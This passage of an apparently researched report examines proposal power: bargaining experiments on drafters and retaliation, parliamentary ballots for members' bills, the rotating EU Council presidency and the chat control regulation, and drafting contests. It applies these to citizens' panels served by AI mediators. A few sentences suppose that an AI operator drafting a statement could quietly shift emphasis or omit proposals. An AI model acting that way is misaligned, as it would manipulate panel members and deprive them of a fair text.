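When nobody may draft twice, a member whose draft has failed should be the partner who will accept the smallest share from the next drafter. Kim tested this in groups of three and seven, under both majority rule and unanimity. Second drafters often left that member out, although she should have accepted almost nothing for her vote.

Drafters may have excluded her to punish her, or because they didn't realise how little she would accept for her vote. To find out, Kim ran another version in which the computer barred a randomly chosen member from drafting. This member was in the same weak position but had done nothing to annoy the others, and drafters were more likely to include her. Kim concludes that retaliation explains a significant part of the exclusion.

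Kim also used the unanimity rule to test whether drafters hold back because they dislike inequality. Under this rule, the first drafter in a patient group should receive less than anyone else, so one who dislikes inequality should receive between that small share and an equal one. Under majority rule, the same dislike would make her take less than the theory predicts. Kim compared the two rules and found that a concern for equality was not the main reason drafters held back. Participants proposed more equal divisions after seeing a reasonable draft fail or seeing a drafter whose proposal had failed left out, which suggests that they feared the same treatment.

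Baranski and Morton also found retaliation in the pooled experiments, against both failed drafters and the people who had voted for them. They point out that a drafter who expects retaliation has a reason to ask for less. In Frechette and colleagues' groups, however, the new drafter showed no clear tendency to leave out the previous drafter after a rejection.

In theory, under a rule against repeat turns, each failed draft lets the next drafter take more. Retaliation makes the rule safer. If later drafters refuse to work with members who have already drafted, they must win votes from members who still have a turn to come and can demand more. But an outside operator has no share of the money to lose, so a panel can punish it only by voting down its later drafts or choosing another drafter.

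### Drafters who can keep the role

Groups sometimes keep a drafter they are satisfied with. In *Persistence of power*, Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2020) had groups divide a series of budgets. In one version, the computer drew a new drafter for each budget. In the other, a drafter whose proposal had passed kept the role as long as a majority supported her. If members ignore the past, the two versions should produce the same divisions.

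When drafters could keep the role, more than 90% of those who drafted first kept it for long stretches. They were generous because they needed continuing support, but often only to the members whose votes they needed. Many paid the same partners in budget after budget and left the same people with nothing.

Groups with the same rules settled into quite different habits:

| Division when the drafter could keep the role | Groups |
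|---|---|
| Equal shares within a bare majority | 31% |
| Equal shares for everybody | 27% |
| Unequal shares within a bare majority | 26% |
| Unequal shares, but something for everybody | 16% |

More than half of the groups regularly left someone out. When drafters were drawn at random, they more often proposed equal shares for the whole group, and long-run earnings were fairly equal because the role kept moving. Some drafters still tried to hold a coalition together across draws by rewarding loyal members and punishing others.

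Behaviour in both versions depended on people remembering what had happened. Small differences in a group's early decisions may therefore matter as much as its formal rules, which makes the results hard to predict for a committee that meets for years. The researchers compare the version with lasting power to the US House of Representatives, which has changed its Speaker only 63 times since 1789.

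A panel could end up with the same arrangement by accident. If it keeps an AI mediator because most members liked the last statement, the operator needs to please only that majority. Drawing a mediator at random for each topic would prevent this, though the panel would sometimes lose one that had served everybody well.

### From dividing money to drafting statements

Money makes proposal power easy to measure, because every participant wants more of it and the experimenter knows how much each one received. If people don't follow a theory in such a simple setting, there is little reason to expect them to follow it in a harder one. The experiments are therefore most useful for checking the theory's assumptions about how people reason, and less useful for estimating how large the drafter's advantage would be in a written statement.

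A few experiments come closer to drafting. The survey describes one by Christiansen and colleagues, in which three people with different favourite positions had to agree on a single policy. In some groups the drafter could also hand out money. First drafts were much more likely to pass in these groups, but the payments also shifted the policy towards one of the two outer members, as theory had predicted. A sentence that mentions one member's special concern may work similarly, winning a vote for the text while the overall recommendation moves away from the median.

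In an experiment on Volden and Wiseman's model of budgets split between private and shared benefits, groups spent much more on the shared benefit than the theory predicts. This is encouraging for statements, where much of the content serves more than one member. But the participants knew exactly what the shared benefit was worth to each of them, and panel members can rarely know that about a paragraph.

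The students defended themselves against a greedy drafter mainly by insisting on something near an equal share. They could do this because a third of $30 is easy to recognise. Members would find it harder to judge their share of a recommendation on transport, because a drafter can give each of them the same number of sentences and still put one member's point in the title and another's in a subordinate clause. Without a clear standard for when to refuse, members may accept less than the students did.

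The anonymous groups also differ from a panel whose members spend several weekends together. People who know one another can retaliate more effectively, but they can also form lasting coalitions like those in the groups where drafters kept their role. The stakes differ too, since a participant who loses $10 in a laboratory does not have to live with the policy.

In most of these experiments, the drafter was a member of the group and her share appeared on everyone's screen, so voters could see at once if she was asking for too much. An outside operator that drafts a statement may instead gain from slightly changing the emphasis or leaving out a proposal. Members would have to notice this before they could vote against it, and comparing the draft with another operator's would make that easier.

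## Parliaments that draw proposers by lot

Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom use lotteries to decide which members may put their own bills to parliament. Ministers control most of the timetable, and the other members draw lots for a share of the remaining time. Like the students in the experiments, the winners are chosen at random, but they propose laws instead of divisions of money. Other members can usually amend the text, and if a bill fails, the existing law stays in force.

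### What goes into the draw

The table is based on the House of Commons of Canada's *Private Members' Business*, the New Zealand Parliament's *Members' Bills Ballots* and, for Britain, the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019). Second reading is the debate and vote on a bill's principle.

| | Canada | New Zealand | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the clerks draw | An order of members' names, once per parliament | Individual bills, whenever a place becomes free | 20 members' names, once per session |
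| Who can win a turn | Members other than ministers and parliamentary secretaries | Members other than ministers | Members other than ministers |
| Places | The first 30 members, then 15 more at a time | At least eight bills awaiting first reading | 20 |
| Time | One hour each sitting day, with two hours for a bill at second reading and two more after committee | Every second Wednesday | 13 Fridays per session, about 65 hours in all |
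| When the text must exist | Before the member joins the queue for debate | Before the draw | By second reading |

In Britain, the order of the 20 names matters because the first seven bills normally get a day's debate, according to UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill ballot to be drawn on Thursday 5 September* (2024). In May 2026, 485 MPs entered, so each had about a 4% chance of a place and a 1.4% chance of one of the top seven.

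Members who win the draw may propose a bill that somebody else wrote. British government departments write "handout bills", usually minor measures that ministers can't find time for, and offer them to winners who have no bill of their own. Outside groups compete for the same places. An MP can enter the British ballot without a title for a bill, and the Hansard Society's *Back to Business* (2024) describes intense lobbying of the winners in the weeks before they must choose one. Sir Desmond Swayne, the Conservative who came first in 2026, wrote in *Motherhood & Apple Pie?* that he had received "a very large correspondence" on behalf of worthy causes. A late draw prevents people from lobbying the drafter beforehand, but the British ballot leaves them weeks to do so afterwards.

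New Zealand's lottery draws from about 90 numbered bills in an old biscuit tin. Each bill has an equal chance, so a party's share of the turns depends on how many of its members have entered one. Parties can influence the odds because a member usually needs the approval of party colleagues to enter a bill. RNZ's *Categories and strategy* (2025) reports that backbenchers from the governing parties enter bills with very narrow aims partly to make an opposition bill less likely to be drawn.

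### How often the bills pass

Between 2010 and 2024, 83 of the 220 British bills that came from the ballot became law, or 38%, according to figures in the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)*. Of roughly 2,300 members' bills that came by other routes, 27 became law, or about 1%. The ballot cannot explain the whole gap, because handout bills raise the success rate of ballot winners and many of the other bills are introduced mainly to publicise a cause.

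Most private members' bills in Britain fail without a vote against them. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*, an explainer from a London think tank, found that only one private member's bill faced a vote at second reading in the 2019–2024 parliament. A few opponents can keep talking until the sitting ends, and supporters can stop them only if 100 MPs vote to close the debate, on a Friday when most are in their constituencies. If a bill requires public spending, only the government can move the resolution that lets a committee consider its clauses. A lottery can therefore give everyone the same chance to propose, while the government, and sometimes a single hostile MP, can still stop the proposal.

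Canada limits these tactics. Debate has fixed hours, and a committee has 60 sitting days to report, with one possible extension of 30. If it misses the deadline, the bill goes back to the house unamended. Bills also survive from one session to the next. Party still makes a large difference after the draw. The six parliaments elected from 2004 to 2019 adopted 63% of proposals from members of the governing party and 23% of those from opposition members.

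1News' *From the biscuit tin* (2024) notes that most bills drawn from the tin in New Zealand also fail. Opposition bills rarely win a majority, but Camilla Belich of the Labour Party gained support for a bill that made it a crime for employers to steal wages, because one of the governing parties voted with the opposition.

### What a turn is worth at the next election

Since chance decides who gets a turn, researchers can compare members who won the draw with those who lost it, almost as they would in an experiment. In 2014, Loewen and colleagues did this for the Canadian parliaments elected in 2004 and 2006, the first two under the present lottery. Governing-party members who won the right to propose received about 2.7 percentage points more of the vote at the next election than those who did not. Opposition members saw no such benefit. This suggests that voters reward proposals that are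 likely to pass.

This pattern did not hold in the next four parliaments. In each, the estimated benefit was smaller for the governing party's winners than for the opposition's. Across all six parliaments, winning the lottery adds an estimated 0.6 points for members in general (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 1.6) and less than 0.1 for members of the governing party. The true overall effect could be zero or as large as 1.6 points, which would have changed the result in about one race in twenty. But if voters rewarded success, the governing party's winners should have continued to benefit more, because governing-party members pass far more of their proposals.

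Researchers have used New Zealand's ballot in a similar way, to look for effects on winners' votes and for private benefits. These are gains to the proposer's career or finances, whereas proposal power concerns the text of the law. A member may have one without the other, by winning votes with a bill that fails or by changing the law without any voter noticing. To measure movement in policy, researchers would have to establish what each entrant wanted and then check whether the law moved more towards the winners' wishes than towards the losers'. The Canadian comparison of vote shares can't show this, whatever the size of the electoral effect.

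### Two draws and one question

Britain's recent bills on assisted dying give some idea of how a lottery affects content. The Cabinet was divided on the issue, the government stayed neutral and MPs could vote according to conscience. This made MPs more like the independent members in bargaining theory than they would be in a party-line vote.

In September 2024, 458 MPs entered the ballot, and Kim Leadbeater, a Labour backbencher, came first. The Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?* traces the progress of her Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill. The bill passed second reading in the House of Commons that November. Its committee took evidence from witnesses, which is unusual for a member's bill, and MPs approved the amended text at third reading, the final Commons vote, in June 2025. In the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, peers tabled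 more than 1,200 amendments, and the bill had spent 14 days in committee there when the session ended. British members' bills can't continue into a new session, so it failed although MPs had approved it twice. Macdonald (2026), in *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*, reported that opponents were accused of a filibuster.

The next draw took place on 21 May 2026. Swayne, who came first, had voted against Leadbeater's bill. Lauren Edwards, a Labour MP who had voted for it, came second and brought it back on 17 June. Care Not Killing (2026), a group that campaigns against assisted dying, counted ten supporters and ten opponents of the earlier bill among the 20 winners.

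The draw probably mattered less for this question than the drama around it suggests. If half of those who enter support a cause, the chance that none of its supporters lands in the top seven is below 1%. It is harder to find a winner who will give up a rare opportunity for it. If one entrant in ten were willing, the top seven would include at least one of them about half of the time. For a cause with many committed supporters, the lottery therefore mainly affects when a bill is debated and who proposes it. Such a cause is likely to get a debate within a few sessions, while one with a single champion may wait for decades.

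MPs voted on the principle or final text three times:

| Date | Sponsor | Stage | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2024 | Leadbeater | Second reading | 330 | 275 |
| 20 June 2025 | Leadbeater | Third reading | 314 | 291 |
| 11 September 2026 | Edwards | Second reading | 270 | 286 |

A majority of 23 in favour in June 2025 (Left Foot Forward, *Here is how every MP voted on the Assisted Dying Bill*) became a majority of 16 against at the last vote (Hits Radio, *MPs reject attempt to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales*), with no general election in between. The yes side lost 44 votes and the no side lost five. The totals don't show how many MPs changed their minds and how many stayed away. In both years, the ballot gave a supporter the right to put the question, but it did not give her a majority.

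Edwards also had much less freedom over the text than a drafter normally has. Under the Parliament Acts, the Commons can pass a law without the consent of the Lords if it approves the same bill in two successive sessions. Supporters wanted to keep this option, so her bill had to be identical, with minor exceptions, to the one MPs passed in June 2025. In the setter model, a drafter who faces defeat moves the text towards the existing law until a majority accepts it. Edwards could not do this before second reading without giving up the option of bypassing the Lords. Nobody can know whether a narrower bill would have passed, but it would not have won over MPs who object to assisted dying in principle.

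Shortage of time can also change what a bill proposes. Swayne decided to limit the scope of his own bill because a broad one takes longer to debate. A drafter in his position writes a modest bill even if a majority would accept a bolder one. The theory of randomly drawn drafters does not include this effect because, in it, drafts go to a vote immediately.

### Drafters without a drafting office

Twelve weeks passed between the draw that Leadbeater won and the first vote on her bill. In *The government has gone the wrong way about legislating on assisted dying*, Rutter and White argued that the main problem was the lack of a preparation period before those weeks, in which a review could have studied foreign experience, consulted the public and worked out safeguards and the consequences for the health service. They had no complaint about the bill's wording, which a very experienced parliamentary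 drafter reportedly wrote, and did not think that MPs examined members' bills much less closely than government ones.

Their model is the review of assisted conception that the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the 1980s, on which Britain based a widely accepted system of regulation. They object that Parliament gives out opportunities to legislate by luck or by the favour of party managers, without checking whether a proposal is ready or has cross-party support. Rutter later told *Prospect* magazine, for its article *A good death*, that it was "the wrong criticism" to say the bill wasn't getting proper scrutiny. She thought people were expecting the Commons to do work it could not do, partly because the government would not take responsibility for the bill.

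This criticism is stronger for a complicated reform than for a small correction to the law, and most successful members' bills are small. It applies as much to the government's decision to leave the issue to a backbencher as to the lottery. Rutter and White themselves thought ministers could have persuaded Leadbeater to choose another subject by promising a government bill later.

Most winners have less help than Leadbeater had. A government lawyer told McKee, in *Are private members' bills the best way to decide difficult issues?*, that government bills start with civil servants, lawyers and policy officials, whereas a backbencher relies largely on a small staff and on freelance or retired drafters. Parliament's own officials offer drafting support to all 20 winners. The top ten can also claim £200 towards drafting, a sum that has not risen since 1971. If a bill seems likely to pass, the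 government's professional drafters step in to make sure it will work as law. Leadbeater praised the help she received from them and from two ministries, although ministers were neutral.

Such help improves the text but returns some influence to the government, whose lawyers know best which clauses are workable. A member whose bill looks unlikely to pass does not get their help, and a badly prepared bill is easier to oppose. Members with equal chances in the draw can therefore still be unequally equipped to write a bill. Canada reduces this gap by offering members help from the house's legislative counsel. In New Zealand, the office that drafts government bills does not work for backbenchers, who can turn to the parliamentary clerks instead.

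New Zealand has dealt with the lack of preparation by requiring members to publish a bill's full text before the draw. Until 2011, they could enter with a title and a short description. Winners often postponed the first debate to promote their bills, and the house sometimes had no business left to debate. Now anyone can study a bill while it waits, and nobody can rewrite it from scratch to suit a lobby that approaches the winner after the draw. Members have to write dozens of bills that may never be debated, but this extra work would be small for a citizens' panel because AI mediators write quickly. Each operator could deposit its draft before the panel draws one, and panel members could also read the drafts that were not drawn.

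Preparation may also affect what a law contains. Jersey and the Isle of Man, two self-governing islands near Britain, have both approved assisted dying. Jersey's government wrote its law after long consultation that included a citizens' jury, while the Isle of Man's came from a backbencher. McKee reports that the two texts differ on how long a patient must be expected to live, how the drug may be given and who counts as a resident. Because this comparison covers only two islands, whose politics may differ anyway, it cannot show how much the drafting process contributed to these differences.

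### What would replace the lottery

If members voted on which bills to debate, the governing majority would choose its own, and the opposition would get no turns. Pundit's *Out of the biscuit tin, into the House* makes this the main argument for New Zealand's random ballot. Party managers could share out turns instead, and in Britain they already control the slots for ten-minute speeches introducing a bill. But they are unlikely to favour a member who wants to raise an issue that divides the party.

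Members' bills have had their greatest effect on divisive questions. In the 1960s, British backbenchers used them to legalise abortion and decriminalise homosexuality, and RNZ suggests that New Zealand might have waited years longer for marriage equality and end-of-life choice without luck in the ballot. These successes suggest that a lottery lets through questions that the people who control the timetable would rather avoid. They do not prove that it picks good subjects, since nobody lists the important bills that were never drawn.

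McKee reports one proposed reform that would reserve more of the time for the bills most likely to succeed. Fewer places would go to hopeless bills, but whoever judged the bills' chances would gain some of the power that the draw takes from the majority. Fixed debating hours on the Canadian model would help against filibusters without creating such a gatekeeper.

A bill can also change the law without passing. In 2018, the MP Wera Hobhouse proposed a ban on "upskirting", taking photographs under someone's clothes without consent. Her bill was eighth on the day's list, with almost no chance of a debate, and one MP, Sir Christopher Chope, blocked it by objecting. It counts as a failure in a table of members' bills, but the publicity that followed the objection helped persuade the government to bring in its own bill, which became law in 2019.

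## The rotating presidency of the EU Council

In the Council of the European Union, national ministers amend and pass EU laws, and member states' governments take turns leading the work. Each state holds the presidency for six months, so Malta leads for as long as Germany. With 27 members, each waits thirteen years between terms. Governments know the order years in advance, unlike New Zealand's backbenchers, who never know whose bill will be drawn.

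### What the holder does

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first version of a law. The Council and the European Parliament each work out a position on it and then negotiate a joint text. According to Häge (2019), in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, ministers and officials from the country holding the presidency chair most Council meetings, keep the single negotiating text and update it as talks proceed. When governments disagree, the presidency writes a compromise proposal. It also speaks for the Council in "trilogues", the three-way talks with the Parliament and the Commission.

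The holder also meets governments one at a time, in talks that Brussels officials call confessionals, to find out what each could ultimately accept. It therefore knows better than anyone else which texts could pass. If it says a clause is needed to keep a country's support, the others can't easily check. Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, mentions a similar opportunity in the trilogues, where the holder can misrepresent the Parliament's position to the other governments, although Commission officials attend and could expose this.

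The EU treaties give the holder almost none of these powers, which rest on custom, and other governments can propose amendments. On most laws the Council decides by qualified majority, which today means at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35% of the population can block a text. The theorem that the current drafter gets everything when members know who will draft next does not apply here, because it assumes that nobody can amend the draft. A government that dislikes the present holder's text can also wait for a holder it likes better.

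Häge distinguishes *scheduling power* from *proposal-making power*. Scheduling power is control over time, such as which laws the Council discusses, how soon and for how long. Proposal-making power is influence over what a law contains, and it comes closest to the drafter's advantage in bargaining theory. The Council's handbook for presidencies allows a holder to set political priorities for its six months but requires it to be "neutral and impartial" about the content. Other governments have good reasons to tolerate scheduling power. A holder's neglect usually delays a law by only six months, and a government that cares about a subject will work harder on it. A biased text, however, directly harms some of the other governments.

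### Control over the Council's time

Working parties of national officials do most of the detailed work on a law. They need scarce meeting rooms and interpreters, which one official from the presidency's delegation allocates. In *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, Häge (2017) collected the dates and lengths of working party meetings from 1995 to 2014 and sorted them into 17 policy areas. After removing long-term trends, he calculated how much of the variation in each area's share of meeting time followed the change of presidency every six months.

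The figure was 37% in research policy, 29% in telecommunications and in development aid, 28% in fisheries, and above 10% in most other areas. It was zero in environmental policy, where one working party handles nearly all laws and by convention meets every week, so the country holding the presidency can add or remove little meeting time.

These figures could have ruled out scheduling power, but they can't fully establish it, because Häge had no direct measure of what each government holding the presidency wanted, and outside events that happened to last about six months would look the same in his data. *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU* addresses part of this gap with the programmes that presidencies published between 1997 and 2017. How much a government itself cared about an issue best explained how much its programme emphasised that issue. Governments therefore plan their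 terms around their own priorities, and meeting time shifts when the term changes.

Control over timing can also affect content. Governments had informally agreed on a law about scrapped cars before Germany took the chair in 1999. Germany postponed formal adoption to the end of its term and used those months to look for allies to form a new blocking minority. Britain opposed a law limiting working hours and stalled the negotiations when it held the chair in 1992. This delayed the law, but according to Häge its supporters may have preferred a pause to talks under a chair they did not trust.

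Alexandrova and Timmermans (2013), in *National Interest versus the Common Good*, found no such advantage in the European Council, the separate body in which presidents and prime ministers set the EU's general direction. Its chair also rotated until the end of 2009. Alexandrova and Timmermans compared the conclusions of its meetings with the annual speeches in which the governments of five member states set out their plans. Holding the presidency did not give any of the five countries more control over the agenda.

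The two results are compatible. Leaders meet rarely, often to deal with a crisis, and their agendas are short enough that each leader notices what is on them. The working parties' calendar has far more room, and few people outside the Council follow it. The European Council study also measured attention to topics, so it provides evidence about scheduling power but not about whether the holder can change the text of a law.

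### Whether laws move towards the holder's wishes

Three studies used the same data to try to measure influence over content. Researchers had asked experts about 66 controversial Commission proposals from around 1999 and 2000, when the EU had 15 members. The experts divided each proposal into issues. For each issue, they placed every government's position, the existing law and the final result on a scale from 0 to 100.

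Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues (2007), in *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making*, predicted each result as an average of the governments' positions, giving more weight to governments with more voting power or a stronger interest in the issue. Giving extra weight to the government holding the presidency improved the prediction, but only for the government that held it in the final stages. Thomson (2008) compared the distance between each government's position and the final result, and also found that results were closer to the position of the government that held the presidency when the Council adopted the law. Warntjen reports that Thomson's effect was significant only at the 10% level, and Häge describes the effects in this literature as rather modest.

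Warntjen objected to comparing distances on different issues. He argued that averaging them is like averaging a company's profits in several currencies without converting them. For example, one law in the data created an education programme. On one issue, 0 meant no money and 100 meant €2.5 billion. On another, 0 meant that the text would refer to a "European Dimension of Education" and 100 to a "European Education Area". A government that moved the result by 20 points would have achieved something very different on each issue.

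He therefore asked the simpler question of whether the result on each of 94 issues was closer to a government's wishes than one would expect if nobody held the chair. He used two benchmarks for the expected result. The first assumes hard bargaining, in which the government whose vote is needed and which is closest to the existing law gets exactly what it wants. The second assumes compromise and uses the same kind of weighted average as Schalk and colleagues. The table shows how often a government did better than the benchmark, with other factors held constant.

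| Benchmark | Does the Commission support the government? | Not in the chair | In the chair at the final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | No | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Hard bargaining | Yes | 32.4% | 55.7% |
| Compromise | No | 28.2% | 43.7% |
| Compromise | Yes | 49.9% | 66.3% |

Holding the presidency at the end helped a government nearly as much as having the Commission's support. However, this estimate rests on few cases. Only one government holds the presidency at the end for each issue, so at most 94 of Warntjen's 1,381 observations are of such a government, and several of these issues often belong to the same law. His method also discards information by counting tiny and huge gains equally.

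### Power over the text or over the timing

Warntjen found no reliable advantage for governments that held the chair earlier in the negotiations, even for those that held it when the Council reached its first political agreement. This is hard to explain if the chair's advantage comes from writing compromise proposals, because presidencies write those throughout the negotiations. He suggests that private information and time pressure matter most at the end. This would fit the theory of revising a standing text, in which the last drafter can have most of the power.

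But the holder may influence only when the Council decides, not what it decides. Suppose that a government would do better than the benchmark on 28 laws out of 100, whoever held the chair. During its term it completes those 28 and half of the other 72, and leaves the remaining 36 to its successors. It then does better than the benchmark on 28 of the 64 laws it completes, or 44%. This rise from 28% to 44% is almost exactly the increase that Warntjen estimated under the compromise benchmark without the Commission's support, yet the holder has not changed the content of any law. Nobody has shown that holders postpone this many laws, but the example shows how strongly timing could affect the estimates.

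The political scientist Mareike Kleine gives a reason to expect such a pattern. As Häge summarises her account, governments only trust the holder of the presidency to judge what others need if it wants nothing special for itself. A holder with an unusual position therefore does not take up the law, because it knows that its compromises would convince nobody. Adopted laws will then tend to be those on which the holder already agreed with the majority.

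Evidence about spending is harder to explain this way, because governments can't postpone a budget as easily as a directive. Häge cites a study by Aksoy, which found that states holding the presidency during budget negotiations received a larger share of the funds. He also cites one by Carnegie and Marinov, which found that states holding the presidency steered more development aid to their former colonies. He finds this surprising, since everyone can see who gains from a budget and the other governments could overrule the one holding the presidency.

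Case studies mostly find less influence over content. France, which chaired the negotiations on the Treaty of Nice in 2000, presented "compromises" that largely repeated its own position and limited discussion of alternatives. But in 2007 Germany gave up its own fairly accommodating line on Russia to build a common position that eastern members could support. *The Presidency Effect* examines such changes of position, which can decide the result when the government in the chair had been in the minority. The presidency then makes agreement easier because its holder gives something up.

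The state holding the presidency probably has a modest advantage in shaping the content of decisions, though part of what the studies measured may be good timing. Work by Arregui and Thomson, cited by Häge, suggests that the holder's influence declined after the EU grew from 15 to 25 members in 2004.

### The cost of changing hands

A government holding the presidency may be close to an agreement when its six months end. Its successor has other priorities, different officials and less knowledge of what each government said in private. An official report recommended twelve-month terms in 1975, and another warned in 1979 that the Council's work had virtually broken down under some presidencies.

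The average time the Council took to reach an agreement rose from 145 days in 1976 to 430 in 2006, according to figures cited in *The Trio Presidency and the Efficiency of Council Decision-Making* (van Gruisen, 2019). Rotation alone can't explain this slowdown, because the presidency already changed every six months in 1976. Over the same period the number of governments rose from nine to 25, the Parliament gained a say over many more laws, and the laws covered more subjects. Rotation may have made the delays worse, since a law that takes longer passes through more presidencies.

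Governments have tried to reduce the drawbacks of rotation while keeping it. From 1981, the previous and next holders of the presidency helped the current one in foreign affairs. In 2002, governments decided that successive holders should agree on three-year programmes. Since January 2007, fixed groups of three states, known as trios, have had to draw up a common agenda for their 18 months, though each state still holds the chair alone for six months. The trios mix large and small states, old and new members, and different regions.

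Van Gruisen tested whether this last change made the Council faster, using 1,927 proposals from 2000 to 2012. He measured the time from the Commission's proposal to the first agreement in the Council. With a shared agenda, a proposal still under discussion was about one and a half times as likely to reach agreement on any given day as a comparable one before 2007 (a hazard ratio of 1.51). If that daily chance stayed constant over a proposal's life, the average wait would fall by about a third. With all of his control variables, the ratio was 1.38, and the wait would fall by just over a quarter.

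His other analysis gives a smaller and less certain effect. He averaged the waiting times by month and compared the 30 months before January 2007 with the 30 months after. Agreements took an estimated 16% or so less time, but the effect is significant only at the 10% level. Ordinary least squares, a more common method, gave an estimate of similar size that was not significant.

All member states adopted shared agendas at once, so van Gruisen had no group without them for comparison. He considered several other explanations for the change:

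- Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in the same month. More members should slow decisions down, so this would hide some of the improvement.
- Germany took the chair in the same month, and a large, experienced government might work faster. Decisions did not slow down again after its term, and the result held when he controlled for the holder's size and experience.
- The Council and the Parliament were increasingly settling laws early in the procedure. The result also held for laws on which the Parliament had only to give an opinion, where such early deals are impossible.

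These checks make a real improvement plausible, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes in how the Council worked caused it. Successive holders also had to coordinate before 2007, under the earlier programmes.

Van Gruisen's most useful finding may be that, before 2007, agreement took longer when the governments whose votes decided the matter were further apart on the left–right scale, but afterwards this distance made almost no difference. He argues that three dissimilar governments settle some disputes among themselves while they prepare the agenda. His data cover only timing, so they can't show whether such talks removed the disputes. He found no similar effect for disagreement about European integration or budget contributions.

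### Where the EU gave up rotation

The Treaty of Lisbon, in force since December 2009, ended rotation for two chairs. The leaders in the European Council now elect its president for a term of two and a half years, renewable once. The High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, chairs the meetings of foreign ministers, and the High Representative's staff chair most of the working parties below them.

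The plan dates from the years before the 2004 enlargement. Equal turns had given every government experience of leading and a visible role. With 25 or more members, each government got these benefits less often, while the number of handovers stayed the same. Häge argues that rotation does the most harm where a policy needs a long time horizon. The European Council sets goals for years ahead, and foreign ministers keep returning to the same conflicts. Under rotation, foreign governments also had to deal with a new EU representative every six months.

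Ministers who make laws in other areas kept the rotating chair. Much of their work is on separate laws, which a new chair can take over one at a time, and the trios were meant to make this easier. So where the EU dropped rotation, it did so mainly to gain continuity. A longer-serving chair also has more time to pursue a personal agenda, so rules about neutrality matter more.

### One law through ten presidencies

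The proposed Child Sexual Abuse Regulation shows how far a change of presidency can alter a text. In May 2022 the Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search users' messages for images of abuse and attempts to groom children. This included encrypted messages, which software would have to scan on the user's own device (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Critics call the law "chat control". France, Czechia, Sweden and Spain each held the presidency without getting the Council to agree on a position. The next presidencies changed the central rule several times.

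| Holder | What the text said about private messages | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, early 2024 | Users must consent to scanning of their photos, videos and links, or they can't send any | Belgium cancelled a vote in June for lack of a majority |
| Hungary, late 2024 | Compulsory scanning covers only abuse images that authorities already know | The Netherlands withheld its support, and no majority emerged |
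| Poland, early 2025 | Services may scan but don't have to | Governments that wanted compulsory scanning refused |
| Denmark, July to October 2025 | Compulsory scanning returns, including for encrypted services | Germany came out against it, and Denmark dropped a planned vote |
| Denmark, November 2025 | Services may scan but don't have to | The Council agreed on its position on 26 November |

The blocking minority stopped compulsory scanning under three different presidencies. Germany has almost a fifth of the EU's population, more than half of what a blocking minority needs, so its decision in October 2025 mattered more than which country held the presidency. Denmark wanted compulsory scanning but ended its term with a text that left scanning voluntary, as Poland's had. The presidency could choose which version governments discussed, but it could not get its preferred version passed. This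 is roughly what Warntjen's hard-bargaining benchmark would predict, because the governments closest to the existing law got their way on the main point.

The supporters of compulsory scanning had rejected a voluntary rule only months earlier. One likely reason they changed their position is that the reversion was about to get worse for them. EU privacy law normally forbids companies to scan private messages, and a temporary exemption that allowed voluntary scanning was due to expire in April 2026. Without an agreement, all scanning might soon have become illegal. Romer and Rosenthal's voters similarly accept an expensive bridge when the old one is about to collapse.

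Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes critics' objection that the text still pressures companies by rewarding or penalising them according to whether they scan "voluntarily". Much of a drafter's purpose can survive in the details when the headline rule changes, which is one reason a single position on a scale is an imperfect measure of influence.

The Council took three and a half years and eight presidencies to reach a position on the Commission's proposal. That is almost three times van Gruisen's average of about 15 months for a first agreement, although a position for talks with the Parliament is not a final decision. Rotation does not explain all of the delay, because a permanent chair would have faced the same blocking minority. A permanent chair who favoured compulsory scanning might also have kept proposing it, whereas rotation at least gave Poland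 a chance to propose the voluntary version.

A shared agenda did not keep the text consistent, however. Poland and Denmark belonged to the same trio, yet Denmark began its term by reversing Poland's approach to the central question. Members of a trio commit to a list of subjects, but each is free to write the compromise during its own presidency. A citizens' panel whose AI mediators take turns would face the same problem if their operators agreed only on the order of topics.

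After the Council reached its position, Cyprus and then Ireland led talks with the Parliament on the governments' behalf. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, described the main dispute in June. The Council wanted to let services choose to scan all users, while the Parliament wanted to require scanning but only of suspects. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reported that a sixth round of political talks on 29 September produced no agreement on private chats. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the law, credited public pressure and the Parliament's firmness with this result in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*.

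According to a confidential German government document that Rudl describes, the Parliament's lead negotiator had accepted compromises that the other political groups' negotiators would not support, so the Irish presidency, with its term running out, was thinking of involving those groups' leaders. Ireland denied having contacted them. Because the presidency sits between the institutions, it can choose whom to negotiate with as well as what to propose, and studies of positions and results would not record that choice.

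Ireland hoped to finish the talks on 8 December 2026. On 2 December, O'Keeffe (2026) reported in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove images of child abuse from the internet, had appealed for an agreement "without delay". By then the proposal was more than four and a half years old. Lithuania will take over the chair in January and will lead the talks for the Council if they are still under way.

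## Several drafts at once and the consistency of the result

Under rotation, a group waits while one text passes from drafter to drafter. Having the drafters work at the same time avoids that wait, but the group must then produce one text from their separate drafts. In a *contest*, each drafter writes a complete text and the group chooses one. In a *merger*, an editor combines the complete texts into a new one. In a *divided text*, each drafter writes a different part.

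### Drafters who want to be chosen

Suppose a panel's median member wants 0.5 and two operators submit drafts at 0.3 and 0.8. Members vote for the closer draft, so everyone below the midpoint of 0.55 votes for 0.3, and it wins. The losing operator could have won with anything between 0.3 and 0.7, but if it had written 0.65, its rival could have won with 0.4. The only pair of drafts that neither operator can gain by changing is 0.5 and 0.5. Harold Hotelling described this pull toward the middle in 1929 for two shops on a street, and Anthony Downs applied it to political parties in 1957. The operators needn't see each other's drafts, because no rival can beat 0.5 and an operator that knows the panel can write it straight away.

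In a contest, a bad reversion no longer helps a drafter, because members compare each draft with its rival.

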